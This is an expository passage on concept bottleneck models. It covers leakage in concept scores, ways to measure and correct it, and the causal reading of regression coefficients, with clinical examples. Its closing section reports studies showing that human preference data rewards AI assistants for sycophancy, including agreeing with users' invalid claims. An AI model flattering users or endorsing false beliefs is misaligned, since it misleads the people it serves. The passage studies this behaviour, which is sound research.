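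Soft scores leak because they are a compressed copy of the image. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes them as a projection of the image into fewer dimensions that preserves some of its structure. Leakage between concepts can also hide a nonlinear effect. In a simulation in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), the outcome depends nonlinearly on one concept's score, and a straight line explains about 80% of the variance. A second concept's score is a function of the first, and adding it lets a linear model recover much of the rest. The second coefficient then describes the shape of the first concept's effect, regardless of what the second concept is called.

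### Training the extractor and the regression

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two stages when people have labelled the concepts. In independent training, the regression learns from the human labels, and the extractor learns separately to reproduce those labels. The regression never sees the extractor's scores during training, so it can't learn to exploit their quirks. In sequential training, the modeller trains the extractor first and then fits the regression to its scores. Any extra information got into the scores by accident, but the regression will use it if it helps. In joint training, both stages learn together by minimising

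λ × (error in the concepts) + (error in the outcome)

Here λ is the weight on the concept labels, not the lasso penalty. Joint training carries the greatest risk of a mismatch, because the extractor can reduce the total loss by shifting its "grey breast" scores in whatever direction helps identify the species. All three methods predicted about equally well in Koh and colleagues' tests, so accuracy can't be used to detect this shift.

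A language model that answers questions about clinical notes and a regression fitted to those answers together form a sequential model. A classifier built on CLIP similarities is also sequential. Neither the language model nor CLIP has learned from the outcome, but their scores can still leak information beyond the named concepts.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed two scores based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) of concept i is

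CTLi = max(0, [I(ĉi, y) − I(ci, y)] / H(y))

Here ĉi is the extractor's score, ci the true value and y the outcome. I is mutual information, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the outcome. CTL is positive when the score contains more information about the outcome than the true value does. A negative difference points to a poorly learned concept, so the formula sets it to zero. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) compares pairs of concepts in the same way, and is positive when two extractor scores contain more information about each other than the concepts' true values do. CTL and ICL both run from 0 to 1, and the researchers average them over all the concepts.

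They illustrated leakage with an outcome that occurs whenever at least one of two concepts is present. If the concepts are independent and each is present in half the cases, knowing the true value of the first removes 38% of the uncertainty about the outcome. If a score for that concept completely revealed the outcome, its CTL would be 0.62.

The researchers trained three models on a problem of this kind. In the hard model, which was trained independently, scores for the first concept were close to 0 or 1, apart from a group of uncertain cases near 0.5. In a joint model with λ = 1, these scores also varied with the second concept and the outcome. In a joint model with λ = 0.01, they followed the outcome more closely than the concept they were named for. Rounding the λ = 1 scores at 0.5 gave essentially the same concept accuracy as the hard model, so anyone who checked only that accuracy would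 have missed the leakage.

Leakage matters when a person corrects a concept. On a dataset of computer-generated 3D shapes, two joint models had perfect concept and task accuracy, to three decimal places. When the researchers replaced every concept score with its true value, the first model's task accuracy did not change, but the second's fell by 67 percentage points. The second model's scores had all been on the correct side of 0.5, but its predictions depended on their exact values.

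Across eight datasets, the correlation with this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL and from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL. Both correlations were lowest for skin lesions, where CTL accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between models. The oracle impurity score, an older measure, did much worse there, with a correlation of −0.06.

CTL measures leakage one concept at a time, so it can miss information that appears only when scores are combined. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) use all the scores together in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*. They train one classifier to predict the outcome from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the extractor's scores. If the scores add no information about the outcome, the second classifier should do no better. The method tracked leakage well in synthetic data, but the estimates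 depended on the type of classifier, and some were negative, even though an amount of information cannot be.

A model can have a low leakage score because it bypasses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an energy-based concept model had a CTL of 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck model, because it predicted the outcome from the image instead. A method that avoids leakage on one dataset may also leak heavily on another. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) found that VLG-CBM avoided leaking outcome information on the CUB birds but had 92% leakage on photographs of celebrities.

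### What causes it

Parisini and colleagues identified several causes of leakage by changing one part of the model at a time. Giving the concept labels too little weight in joint training increased leakage. More weight reduced it, but never to zero, and too much could harm the predictions or increase leakage again. Scores with more freedom than the concept needs also leaked more. For example, unbounded log-odds scores for yes-or-no concepts leaked more than probabilities between 0 and 1.

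An incomplete concept list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the researchers' example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy image, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the concept list. If the image contains hints of spread, joint training can encode them in the tumour-grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade then also changes the model's hidden estimate of whether the cancer has spread.

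The remaining cause is that logistic regression leaves out any interactions that nobody has added as features. When the true outcome contained interactions, models with a linear second stage leaked more in 7 of 9 comparisons, because the extractor distorted the concept scores to encode the interactions missing from the regression. The regression then makes the model look simpler than it is, since the opaque extractor still contains the interaction.

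Parisini and colleagues therefore recommend first fitting several models, from linear to flexible, on the true concept labels. If only the flexible model does well, the regression needs interactions. If none does, the list of concepts is incomplete. This test can mislead if the annotators already knew the diagnosis. That may have happened with their skin-lesion data, where 18 visual signs separated benign from malignant lesions with a suspiciously high 99.9% accuracy.

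### Accuracy with random words

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced an image classifier's concepts with random strings such as "hboxpfschan", and separately with words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law. With either list, the classifier still sorted more than 85% of photographs correctly into 100 classes.

The explanation is simple algebra. Let a be the list of activations that a network computes from a picture. If the extractor is linear, the concept scores are Wca, where Wc is a table of weights. If the classifier is also linear, its output is

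WfWca = Wa

The two tables multiply into a single table W, which is an ordinary linear classifier on the activations. ResNet-50, the network tested, represents each picture as 2,048 numbers. The researchers' list of 2,500 random strings gives enough different weighted sums of those numbers to keep almost all the information in them. The concept names then have no influence on the predictions.

Neither high accuracy nor a small accuracy gap between a concept model and a standard network is therefore evidence that the model uses its concepts as named. This weakens the results of Oikarinen and colleagues' label-free models, which use a linear extractor. But their sparse final layer limits the combinations it can form, so the algebra doesn't fully apply. *VLG-CBM* (2024) reports that random concepts approach the accuracy of carefully chosen ones as the list grows, and proposes limiting the number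 of concepts a model effectively uses.

Tapli and colleagues reduce the leakage by making the extractor non-linear, with a ReLU between two layers. Replacing relevant concepts with random strings then lowers accuracy by about 25 percentage points. But the non-linear model was about 85% accurate with relevant concepts, so it must still have reached about 60% with random strings, far above the 1% expected by chance, which means some leakage remains.

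They also suggest checking the concept list before training. For each picture, they turn the 100 highest concept scores into shares that add up to 1 and calculate their entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out. On the 100-class photographs, relevant concepts had an entropy of 3.66 and random strings 4.57, close to the maximum of 4.61. The gap was much narrower for the birds, with entropies of 4.31 and 4.55.

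### Is some leakage harmless?

Most researchers treat leakage as a defect, but Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that concept lists are almost always incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will often be too inaccurate to be useful. In one test with only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, a model without leakage identified the species 47.6% of the time. A hybrid model that added 500 unnamed features reached 73.3%, and it predicted the concepts about as well as the model without leakage.

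The missing concepts may not explain the whole gap. When Parisini and colleagues gave a small neural network the true values of 22 bird concepts, it correctly identified 83.6% of the birds. This suggests that errors in the extracted concepts and the limits of a linear model also lowered the non-leaky model's accuracy, although that model may have used a different list of concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if two conditions hold. The unnamed part of the model must contain what the named concepts miss about the outcome, and the information about each named concept must stay in the part that changes when someone corrects that concept. To encourage this, training adds a penalty for wrong predictions made with every concept set to its true value.

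For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five concepts with the largest weights in the hybrid model with the top five in the non-leaky model. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five. Two non-leaky models trained from different random seeds shared 4.45, while a hybrid model without the extra penalty shared only 2.01 with the non-leaky one. With the right training, leakage apparently does not have to change which named concepts matter most.

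That is reassuring about the ranking, but the table of coefficients is still incomplete. The comparison doesn't cover the sizes of the weights, and 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. Reading a coefficient also requires holding the other features fixed, and no one can picture doing that with 500 unnamed features. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts gives only a partial explanation anyway, so the more accurate model is the better choice. The explanation of the outcome is indeed partial, but a non-leaky model's coefficients still account for its whole prediction from the concept values, while the hybrid's named coefficients account for only part of its prediction.

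In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that training a score to predict a concept ensures that it contains information about the concept, but doesn't prevent it from containing other information about the image. In one of their tests, a model had to identify an object's shape from concepts that provide little information about shape. A standard concept bottleneck model was 99.9% accurate. The researchers then added a penalty that pulls each score towards a fixed value for "present" or "absent", which limits the other information it can carry. At the highest penalty, accuracy fell to 24.9%, so most of the original accuracy had come from this extra information, known as leakage.

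The same penalty reduced accuracy less on ordinary photographs, from 77.6% to 73.5% for birds and from 91.1% to 88.7% for animals. It also removed less of the leakage. In a test with ten everyday classes, the scores initially removed 18.5% of the uncertainty about attributes left off the concept list, and still removed 17.6% at the highest penalty. A bottleneck with no leakage would therefore probably lose more accuracy than the 2 to 4 points lost on photographs.

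*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a middle position, accepting that extra information about the outcome can make a model more capable but treating leakage between concepts as always undesirable. Accepting the extra information seems too generous for someone reading coefficients, since either kind of leakage can make a coefficient describe something other than the concept it is named after.

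Someone who corrects a concept may worry instead about whether the correction will improve the prediction. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the conditions for benign leakage don't guarantee that it will. The unnamed features stay the same when a user corrects a concept, so the model may receive a combination of features that was not in its training data.

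They tested hybrid models on birds with 80 different lists of 50 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty made the predictions slightly better on average once all 50 concepts were correct. But users rarely check 50 concepts. When they corrected the concepts one at a time in random orders, the average error rose above its starting level at some point in 91.2% of the orders. Adding a penalty on steps that increase the error reduced this share to 51.4%, with almost no change in accuracy.

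The harm was usually small. The largest increase in the error measure along these orders averaged 0.0054 with the first penalty and 0.0004 with both, whereas correcting all 50 concepts in a model with neither penalty raised it by 0.0198. A hospital could reasonably accept a leaky model if it had tested the corrections its doctors are likely to make, but those tests wouldn't justify reading the model's coefficients as facts about the named signs. To read them that way, a modeller should keep extra information out of the scores, even if this makes the model somewhat less accurate.

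### Extraction errors and odds ratios

Hard concepts remove the graded confidence that carries most leakage, but *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that they may still leak. One reason is that mistakes can carry information. If the extractor wrongly answers "yes" more often for patients who have the outcome, a regression fitted to its answers will use those mistakes to predict the outcome.

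Suppose a concept is truly present in 20% of controls (patients without the outcome) and 40% of cases (patients with it). The true odds ratio is 2.67. The extractor has a sensitivity of 0.85, so it finds 85% of the patients who have the concept. Its specificity is 0.95, so it wrongly answers "yes" for 5% of those who don't. Among cases, the share of "yes" answers is

0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.37

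The same calculation gives 21% for controls. The table also shows what happens if the specificity is only 0.85 among cases.

| Concept values | "Yes" in controls | "Yes" in cases | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 20% | 40% | 2.67 |
| Same error rates in both groups | 21% | 37% | 2.21 |
| Specificity of 0.85 in cases | 21% | 43% | 2.84 |

The odds ratio moves towards 1 if the error rates are the same in both groups, but it can move either way if they differ. If the concept were truly present in 20% of both groups, the lower specificity in cases would produce an odds ratio of 1.54 when the true value is 1.

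Unequal rates can arise without any bias in the language model. CHiLL keeps the highest answer from any piece of a note, so a longer note has more chances of a false "yes". Suppose each piece has a 1% chance of a false "yes", independently of the others. Specificity is then 0.95 for notes with 5 pieces and 0.85 for notes with 16. If sicker patients have notes about three times as long, the difference in length alone produces the last row of the table.

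Errors in a concept's value distort its odds ratio most when the concept is rare. If a sign is present in 2% of controls and 4% of cases, the true odds ratio is 2.04. Detecting the sign with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 in both groups reduces the odds ratio to 1.26, because most of the "yes" answers are then false.

In a model with several concepts, errors in one concept's values also affect the other concepts' coefficients. Take a linear regression in which smoking has a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome and 0.6 with coughing, and coughing adds nothing once smoking is known. With error-free values, the standardised coefficients are 0.40 for smoking and 0 for coughing. If the extracted smoking values have a correlation of only 0.8 with the true values, and the errors are unrelated to coughing and the outcome, the coefficients become 0.27 and 0.11. Coughing now has a positive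 coefficient because it provides information about true smoking status that the extracted values miss.

### Corrections with a hand-labelled subsample

If the modeller knows the error rates, the correction for a single concept is short:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the cases with equal error rates, this gives (0.37 − 0.05) / 0.80 = 0.40, the correct value. But the error rates must come from the right group. If the specificity in cases is really 0.85 and the modeller uses 0.95, the formula gives 47.5% instead of 40%. The corrected odds ratio is then 3.62, which is further from the true value than the uncorrected 2.84.

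Two newer methods avoid estimating separate error rates and work for a whole regression. Both need people to label a random subsample of the cases. Prediction-powered inference fits the regression by minimising

L(extracted values, all cases) + [L(human labels, subsample) − L(extracted values, subsample)]

where L is the average logistic loss. The part in brackets estimates how much the extractor's mistakes change the loss, and adding it removes their effect on average. Design-based supervised learning, which social scientists use for texts labelled by language models, applies a similar correction to the equations that determine the coefficients. It weights each hand-labelled case by 1 divided by its probability of selection, so the modeller can deliberately label more of the rare cases.

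Both methods allow the extractor to make different mistakes in cases and controls. But they require the modeller to know each case's chance of being selected for labelling, so notes that someone labelled because they looked interesting are unsuitable. Both methods also assume that the human labels are correct.

The gain in precision depends on how accurate the extractor is. Suppose a person labels a random 200 of 5,000 cases to estimate the share that have the concept. These labels alone give a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. The extracted values for all 5,000 cases give a standard error of 0.7 points, but their estimate is centred on 37% when the correct value is 40%. Combining the two in this way gives an estimate centred on 40% with a standard error of 2.2 points, about as precise as 500 human labels. If the extractor's sensitivity and specificity were both only 0.70, the basic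 correction would be less precise than using the human labels alone. Later versions of prediction-powered inference give the extracted values less weight when they are this inaccurate.

For new patients from the same population and the same extractor, the uncorrected coefficients are better for prediction. The corrected coefficients describe the true concepts, but the model in use receives extracted values, which contain errors. A modeller who wants both to predict and to report associations may therefore need two sets of coefficients, and should refit the predictive set whenever the extractor changes.

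### Tests for a fitted model

The quickest test for leakage is to convert soft concept values to hard ones, refit the regression and compare the accuracy. A large drop suggests leakage but doesn't prove it, because hard values also discard real uncertainty about the concept. Either leakage or the loss of that uncertainty could explain why CHiLL's soft values outperformed its hard ones.

A more direct test is to keep the coefficients, replace the extracted values in a test sample with human labels and predict again. Parisini and colleagues consider a fall in accuracy reliable evidence of leakage in an ordinary concept bottleneck model, but warn that leakage can exist without a fall. If the soft scores never come near 0 or 1, entering the labels as 0 and 1 would test the model outside its normal range. Koh and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by using the 5th and 95th percentiles of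 the scores for "absent" and "present". Refitting the regression on the human labels also shows which coefficients depended on the extractor.

The modeller can test whether the names matter by replacing the concepts with the same number of random ones and refitting with the same penalty. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) uses random phrases, generated without reference to the dataset, as a standard baseline. If the random concepts predict nearly as well as the real ones, the model's accuracy is not evidence for its explanations. For clinical notes, nonsense questions would mostly get the answer "no", so unrelated questions with varied answers make a better control.

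Finally, the modeller should compare the extractor's error rates in patients with and without the outcome. The people who label the notes must not know which patients had the outcome. A check of 200 patients from each group would usually reveal the example's gap between specificities of 0.95 and 0.85, because the gap would be about 2.7 times its standard error.

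## What coefficients can and cannot show about causes

Even when every concept value is correct, it is easy to read too much into a coefficient. Suppose a model predicts hospital readmission from discharge notes and gives "smokes" a coefficient of +0.8. A doctor might want that number to answer any of three questions:

- If someone changed the value of "smokes" from 1 to 0, how would the model's output change?
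- If someone deleted the mention of smoking from the note, how would the output change?
- If the patient had stopped smoking, would the risk of readmission be different?

If only the smoking value changes from yes to no, the coefficient fully determines the effect, a fall of 0.8 in the log-odds. The effect of editing the note also depends on the extractor. Deleting the sentence "smokes heavily, with a morning cough" may also change the value of "chronic cough", and the output then changes by both coefficients. If another line mentions nicotine patches, the extractor may still record the patient as a smoker, and the output stays the same. What would happen to a patient who quit depends on the patient's body and medical care. To predict that, the modeller has to know why the smokers in the data came back to hospital more often.

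The three answers can differ even more for images. The invented mole weights from the first section were 1.90 for a blue-white veil, 0.50 for more than one colour and −0.80 for even pigment. Changing the veil's value from 0 to 1 adds 1.90 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 7. But painting a veil onto a photograph of an evenly brown mole also adds a second colour and makes the pigment uneven. If the extractor registers all three changes, the log-odds rise by 3.20, which multiplies the odds by about 25. Tattooing a veil onto the patient's skin would not cause cancer, because the veil is a useful sign of melanoma only as an effect of the disease.

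### Editing the image or text

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, gave the question about edits a formal definition. The causal concept effect of a concept C on a classifier f is

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here I is an image and E is an average over images. do(C = 1) means putting the concept into the image without changing anything else, rather than selecting images that already contain it. In the researchers' example, cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8 in the training photographs, but the classifier has learned to recognise bicycles without relying on cars, so erasing the cars hardly changes its output. A method based on correlations may still list "car" as a reason for the answer "bicycle".

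In one experiment, researchers trained a network to classify pictures of a single coloured bar as horizontal or vertical. In the training set, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green, but the network learned to ignore colour. When the researchers recoloured a bar, the prediction stayed the same, so the causal concept effect of colour was zero. TCAV, a widely used method that looks for a concept's direction in a network's internal values, gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) explains that TCAV measures an association between the concept and the prediction, while the causal concept effect measures how much changing the concept changes the prediction.

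Most edits are harder than recolouring a bar. To measure how a "doctor" classifier responds to gender, someone would have to replace each male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and position. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ in one concept. They warn that the model can learn the same correlations as the classifier and produce cars when asked for bicycles, so using it probably reduces confounding without removing it. The definition also assumes that an editor can change one concept without changing the others. This is impossible for mutually exclusive concepts, and the veil on the brown mole shows that the assumption can fail for overlapping concepts too.

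For text, *CEBaB* (2022) also defines the effect for a single document. This definition compares the classifier's output for the document with its output for the version that would have existed had one concept been different and the other circumstances the same. This matters because an average can hide effects that go in opposite directions.

*Linearly-Interpretable Concept Embedding Models for Text Analysis* (2024) used causal concept effects to compare text classifiers. Standard concept bottleneck models responded only weakly to their concepts, while models that represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score responded more strongly. The paper counts the stronger response as an advantage because every concept in its tests was relevant to the task. A strong response would be a fault if the concept should have no influence, but the paper leaves confounding concepts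 to future work.

Confounding can also enter through the labels people give the training images. Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, found examples in the CUB bird photographs. In one picture of a pelagic cormorant, the colours of the surroundings apparently led the annotator to record a green back with full certainty, although the average score for the species is 0.12. To correct such errors, they replaced each concept label with the average for the bird's species, trained the extractor to predict these averages, and then fitted the classifier to the extractor's output. For the cormorant, the extractor gave "green back" a score of 0.11. The correct species was among the model's top five guesses for 49.3% of test photographs, up from 39.5%.

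The method assumes that the confounder is unrelated to the species, which is doubtful because seabirds usually appear near water. It also gives each bird the training labels of a typical member of its species, and these are wrong for a bird with unusual colouring. The method fails for a yes-or-no diagnosis because each concept then has only two possible averages, one for melanoma and one for harmless moles. The labels for "irregular border" and "blue-white veil" would be perfectly correlated, and neither would add information beyond the diagnosis.

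### One regression, several kinds of effect

Editing images and notes shows how a classifier responds to the changes. To estimate what would happen to a patient, a modeller needs assumptions about what causes what. Even when those assumptions are correct, the coefficients in a model can rarely all be interpreted in the same way.

*The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) names a common mistake after the layout of medical articles. Table 1 usually describes the participants, and Table 2 often lists the adjusted odds ratios from a single regression. The paper's example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke within ten years. In the causal diagram below, each arrow points from a cause to something it directly affects.

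age → smoking, HIV infection, stroke

smoking → HIV infection, stroke

HIV infection → stroke

A logistic regression predicts stroke from age, smoking and HIV status. Age and smoking are confounders for HIV because they affect both infection and stroke, so the model should adjust for them. The HIV coefficient then measures the total effect of infection. But HIV is a mediator for smoking, since smoking raises the risk of stroke partly by making infection more likely. The model holds HIV status fixed, so the smoking coefficient leaves out that part of the effect. The age coefficient leaves out even more of age's effect, because the model holds both smoking and HIV status fixed.

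Now suppose that chronic stress, which nobody measured, makes people more likely both to smoke and to have a stroke. The HIV coefficient is still correct, because adjusting for smoking blocks the path from stress to HIV. The other two go wrong:

| Feature | What the coefficient measures | If nobody measured stress |
|---|---|---|
| HIV infection | Total effect | Still the total effect |
| Smoking | Direct effect, without the path through HIV | Mixed with the effect of stress |
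| Age | Direct effect, without the paths through smoking and HIV | Biased by the adjustment for smoking |

The bias in the age coefficient is the least obvious, since stress is unrelated to age in the whole population. Suppose older people are more likely to smoke. Young people who smoke are then more likely to have some other reason, often stress. Among smokers, the young are therefore more stressed than the old, so some of the effect of stress appears in the age coefficient as an effect of youth. Smoking is called a collider here because age and stress both influence it, and adjusting for a collider creates an association between its causes.

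The solution is to fit a separate regression for each effect. The total effect of age needs a model with age alone. The total effect of smoking needs age and stress but not HIV. Lecture notes on the website of a program for drawing causal diagrams, DAGitty's *The Table 2 Fallacy*, conclude that usually at most one coefficient in a regression is a total causal effect. Exceptions exist when the features don't affect one another. (Westreich and Greenland assume that strokes are rare, so that non-collapsibility doesn't complicate the comparison.)

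Coefficients on interaction terms can also reflect confounding. If HIV raises the log-odds of stroke more in smokers than in nonsmokers, the product of the two features gets a positive coefficient. The difference between the groups may be real, but if it arises because smokers are under more stress, and not from smoking itself, quitting won't reduce the effect of HIV on stroke risk.

Estimating each risk factor's effect with a separate model sometimes changes the results little. *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy* used records of 2,963,888 births in California to study whether preeclampsia, a blood-pressure disorder of pregnancy, leads to preterm birth. The same model also gave estimates for three other risk factors, and the researchers recalculated each with its own model. The estimate for an earlier preterm birth rose by 10%. The risk ratio for alcohol abuse fell by 23% when they adjusted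 for drug abuse, which the first model had left out. The estimate for the mother's education hardly changed.

Those researchers had at least chosen their main model to study one exposure. A lasso selects concepts for how well they predict the outcome, so a typical concept model has no main exposure that the other features were chosen to adjust for. Reading every coefficient as a direct effect doesn't solve this. Westreich and Greenland point out that holding the other features fixed in real people can be unethical or impossible, even with only three features. For example, nobody could keep people's smoking and HIV status constant as they age.

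### Confounders, mediators and selection

Concept lists make all these errors likely, because an extractor can create a feature from anything visible in an image or mentioned in a note.

Severity of illness can be a confounder when a model predicts death from chest X-rays. Hospitals often X-ray very ill patients in bed with a portable machine, so "taken at the bedside" may be a strong predictor of death. Suppose 20% of patients are severely ill. Of these, 70% have a bedside X-ray and 20% die. Among the rest, 10% have a bedside X-ray and 2% die. Suppose also that the type of X-ray has no effect on survival, so getting rid of the portable machines would not prevent any deaths. The concept would still have a coefficient of about +1.5, because 13.5% of patients with a bedside X-ray die, compared with 3.4% of the others. Adding "severely ill" to the model would bring the coefficient to zero if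 the extractor measured severity without error.

Clinical notes contain many mediators, because doctors record the consequences of a condition along with the condition itself. Suppose smoking raises the share of patients with chronic lung disease from 10% to 40%. Lung disease adds 1.0 to the log-odds of dying in hospital, and smoking adds 0.2 in other ways. If deaths are rare and nothing confounds the comparison, a model with smoking as its only feature gives smoking a coefficient of about 0.56. Adding "has chronic lung disease" reduces this to 0.2. The smaller coefficient is right for comparing two patients who both have chronic lung disease or both lack it. As an estimate of the total harm from smoking, it is too low because it omits the harm smoking does by causing lung disease, which is most of the total.

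Selection effects arise from the way cases enter the dataset. For example, a hypothetical clinic removes and tests a mole if its border is irregular or if the patient says it has changed recently. In this example, an irregular border triples the odds of melanoma, and a recent change multiplies them by ten. The two features are unrelated, and 10% of all moles have changed recently. The odds of melanoma for a mole with neither feature are 1 in 100. Only the border is visible in a photograph, so an image model can't include the change.

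| Moles in the data | Melanoma with regular border | Melanoma with irregular border | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| All moles | 1.8% | 4.9% | +1.04 |
| Only moles the clinic tested | 9.1% | 4.9% | −0.66 |

Every tested mole with a regular border was tested because it had changed, which is the more dangerous sign. A model trained on the clinic's test results therefore predicts a lower risk when the border is irregular. Unlike in the bedside X-ray example, this would also make predictions worse if someone used the model on moles that no doctor had already selected.

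### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example of a misleading sign comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a system that learned readable rules from the data linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying. Logistic regression also gave asthma a negative weight.

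The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The doctors on the project also thought that people with asthma notice breathing problems early and get to hospital sooner, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

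Invented numbers show how the sign reverses. Suppose 11% of patients without asthma die, which is close to the 10.86% who died among the 14,199 patients in one of the project's datasets. Suppose also that 20% of patients with asthma would die without intensive treatment, but 8% die with it.

| Care for patients with asthma | Risk of death | Log-odds compared with other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive treatment, as in the data | 8% | −0.35 |
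| No intensive treatment | 20% | +0.70 |

The regression gives asthma a coefficient of −0.35. That is the correct coefficient for predicting how many patients will die next year under the same care, and changing it would make the forecast worse. But suppose the hospital uses the model to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 10%. Patients with asthma, at 8%, would lose the treatment that kept their risk low, and 200 of every 1,000 would die instead of 80.

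Caruana and colleagues note that a modeller can easily change the asthma weight to zero or a positive number. But the modeller can't estimate the right number from the records, because they contain few patients with asthma who went without intensive treatment. With a weight of zero, the model would give these patients the same 11% as everyone else, still far below 20%. Deleting the feature and refitting could also move part of the negative weight to a related feature in the data, such as wheezing. When the researchers fitted a newer kind of readable model to the same patients, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. They suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause, and recommended further investigation.

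If a hospital acted on the asthma coefficient, patients with asthma would die far more often than predicted, which would expose the mistake. Other mistakes stay hidden. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, the hospital starts treating only those with the longest predicted survival. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer get treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the policy harms these patients, and the mistake stays hidden because their early deaths match the prediction.

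Suppose that when everyone got radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast tumours lived for six months. Without treatment, only 20% of patients with fast tumours live that long. If the groups are the same size and the hospital uses the model to withhold radiotherapy from patients with fast tumours, the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. Anyone monitoring only the AUC would think the new policy had succeeded, even though it halved six-month survival among those patients.

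Conversely, if a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and treatment then prevents many of the attacks, the model's predictions will look worse because it helped. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, in their simplified setting, that a model well calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it is useless for treatment decisions, because good calibration at both times means that the outcomes did not change.

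### What people reward in a chatbot's answer

Researchers have also used regression on concept features to study why AI assistants flatter their users. Companies train assistants partly on people's judgments of which of two responses is better. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether these judgments reward sycophancy, which means seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong.

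They took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. A language model, Claude 2, suggested possible features, and the researchers merged those with similar meanings. GPT-4 then compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. (The paper's appendix lists 24, because it counts agreement with stated and with implied beliefs separately.) The model was

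P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(a1f1 + a2f2 + ... + a23f23)

Each f is +1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The researchers fitted the model by Bayesian logistic regression, which gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient. They assumed beforehand that every coefficient was probably close to zero, which acts similarly to a lasso penalty.

The regression used a couple of dozen named features and predicted 71.3% of people's choices in a held-out set of 1,000 pairs. An opaque preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, did about as well, reaching about 72%. The 71.3% may be slightly too high, because the researchers also used held-out accuracy to set the strength of the penalty.

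No single feature had much influence. The strongest raised the probability that people preferred a response from 50% to about 56%, a coefficient of 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone predicted more. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. The estimates for stated and implied beliefs had a correlation of −0.3, the strongest of any pair, so the researchers reported the two features' joint effect.

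The researchers refitted the model with one feature left out at a time to see whether hidden confounders might matter, and the broad pattern held. This is a useful check on the listed features, but it can't reveal the influence of an unlisted one, such as the length of the response. They also argued that labelling errors were not a serious concern in such a large dataset. A large dataset does reduce random noise in the estimates, but more data would not help if GPT-4 tended to label well-written responses as closer to the user's beliefs. Results were similar when Claude 2 did the labelling, which is somewhat reassuring, although two language models can share a bias.

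The largest gap in the analysis was that its definition of matching the user's beliefs included agreeing with a user who is right, which is good behaviour. The regression included truthfulness as a separate feature but no interaction between the two features, so matching the user's beliefs had the same coefficient whether those beliefs were true or false.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two cases. The researchers, at Meta Superintelligence Labs, examined HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (votes from users of a public website) and Community Alignment (annotators from five countries). A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and scored how far each response agreed with it, from 0 to 6. The researchers then calculated how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less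 agreeable one, rather than fitting a regression. The table's last column gives the same difference for inappropriate agreement, which means failing to challenge a claim that needs correction. All figures are in percentage points.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 | +2.3 |
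| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 | +0.1 |

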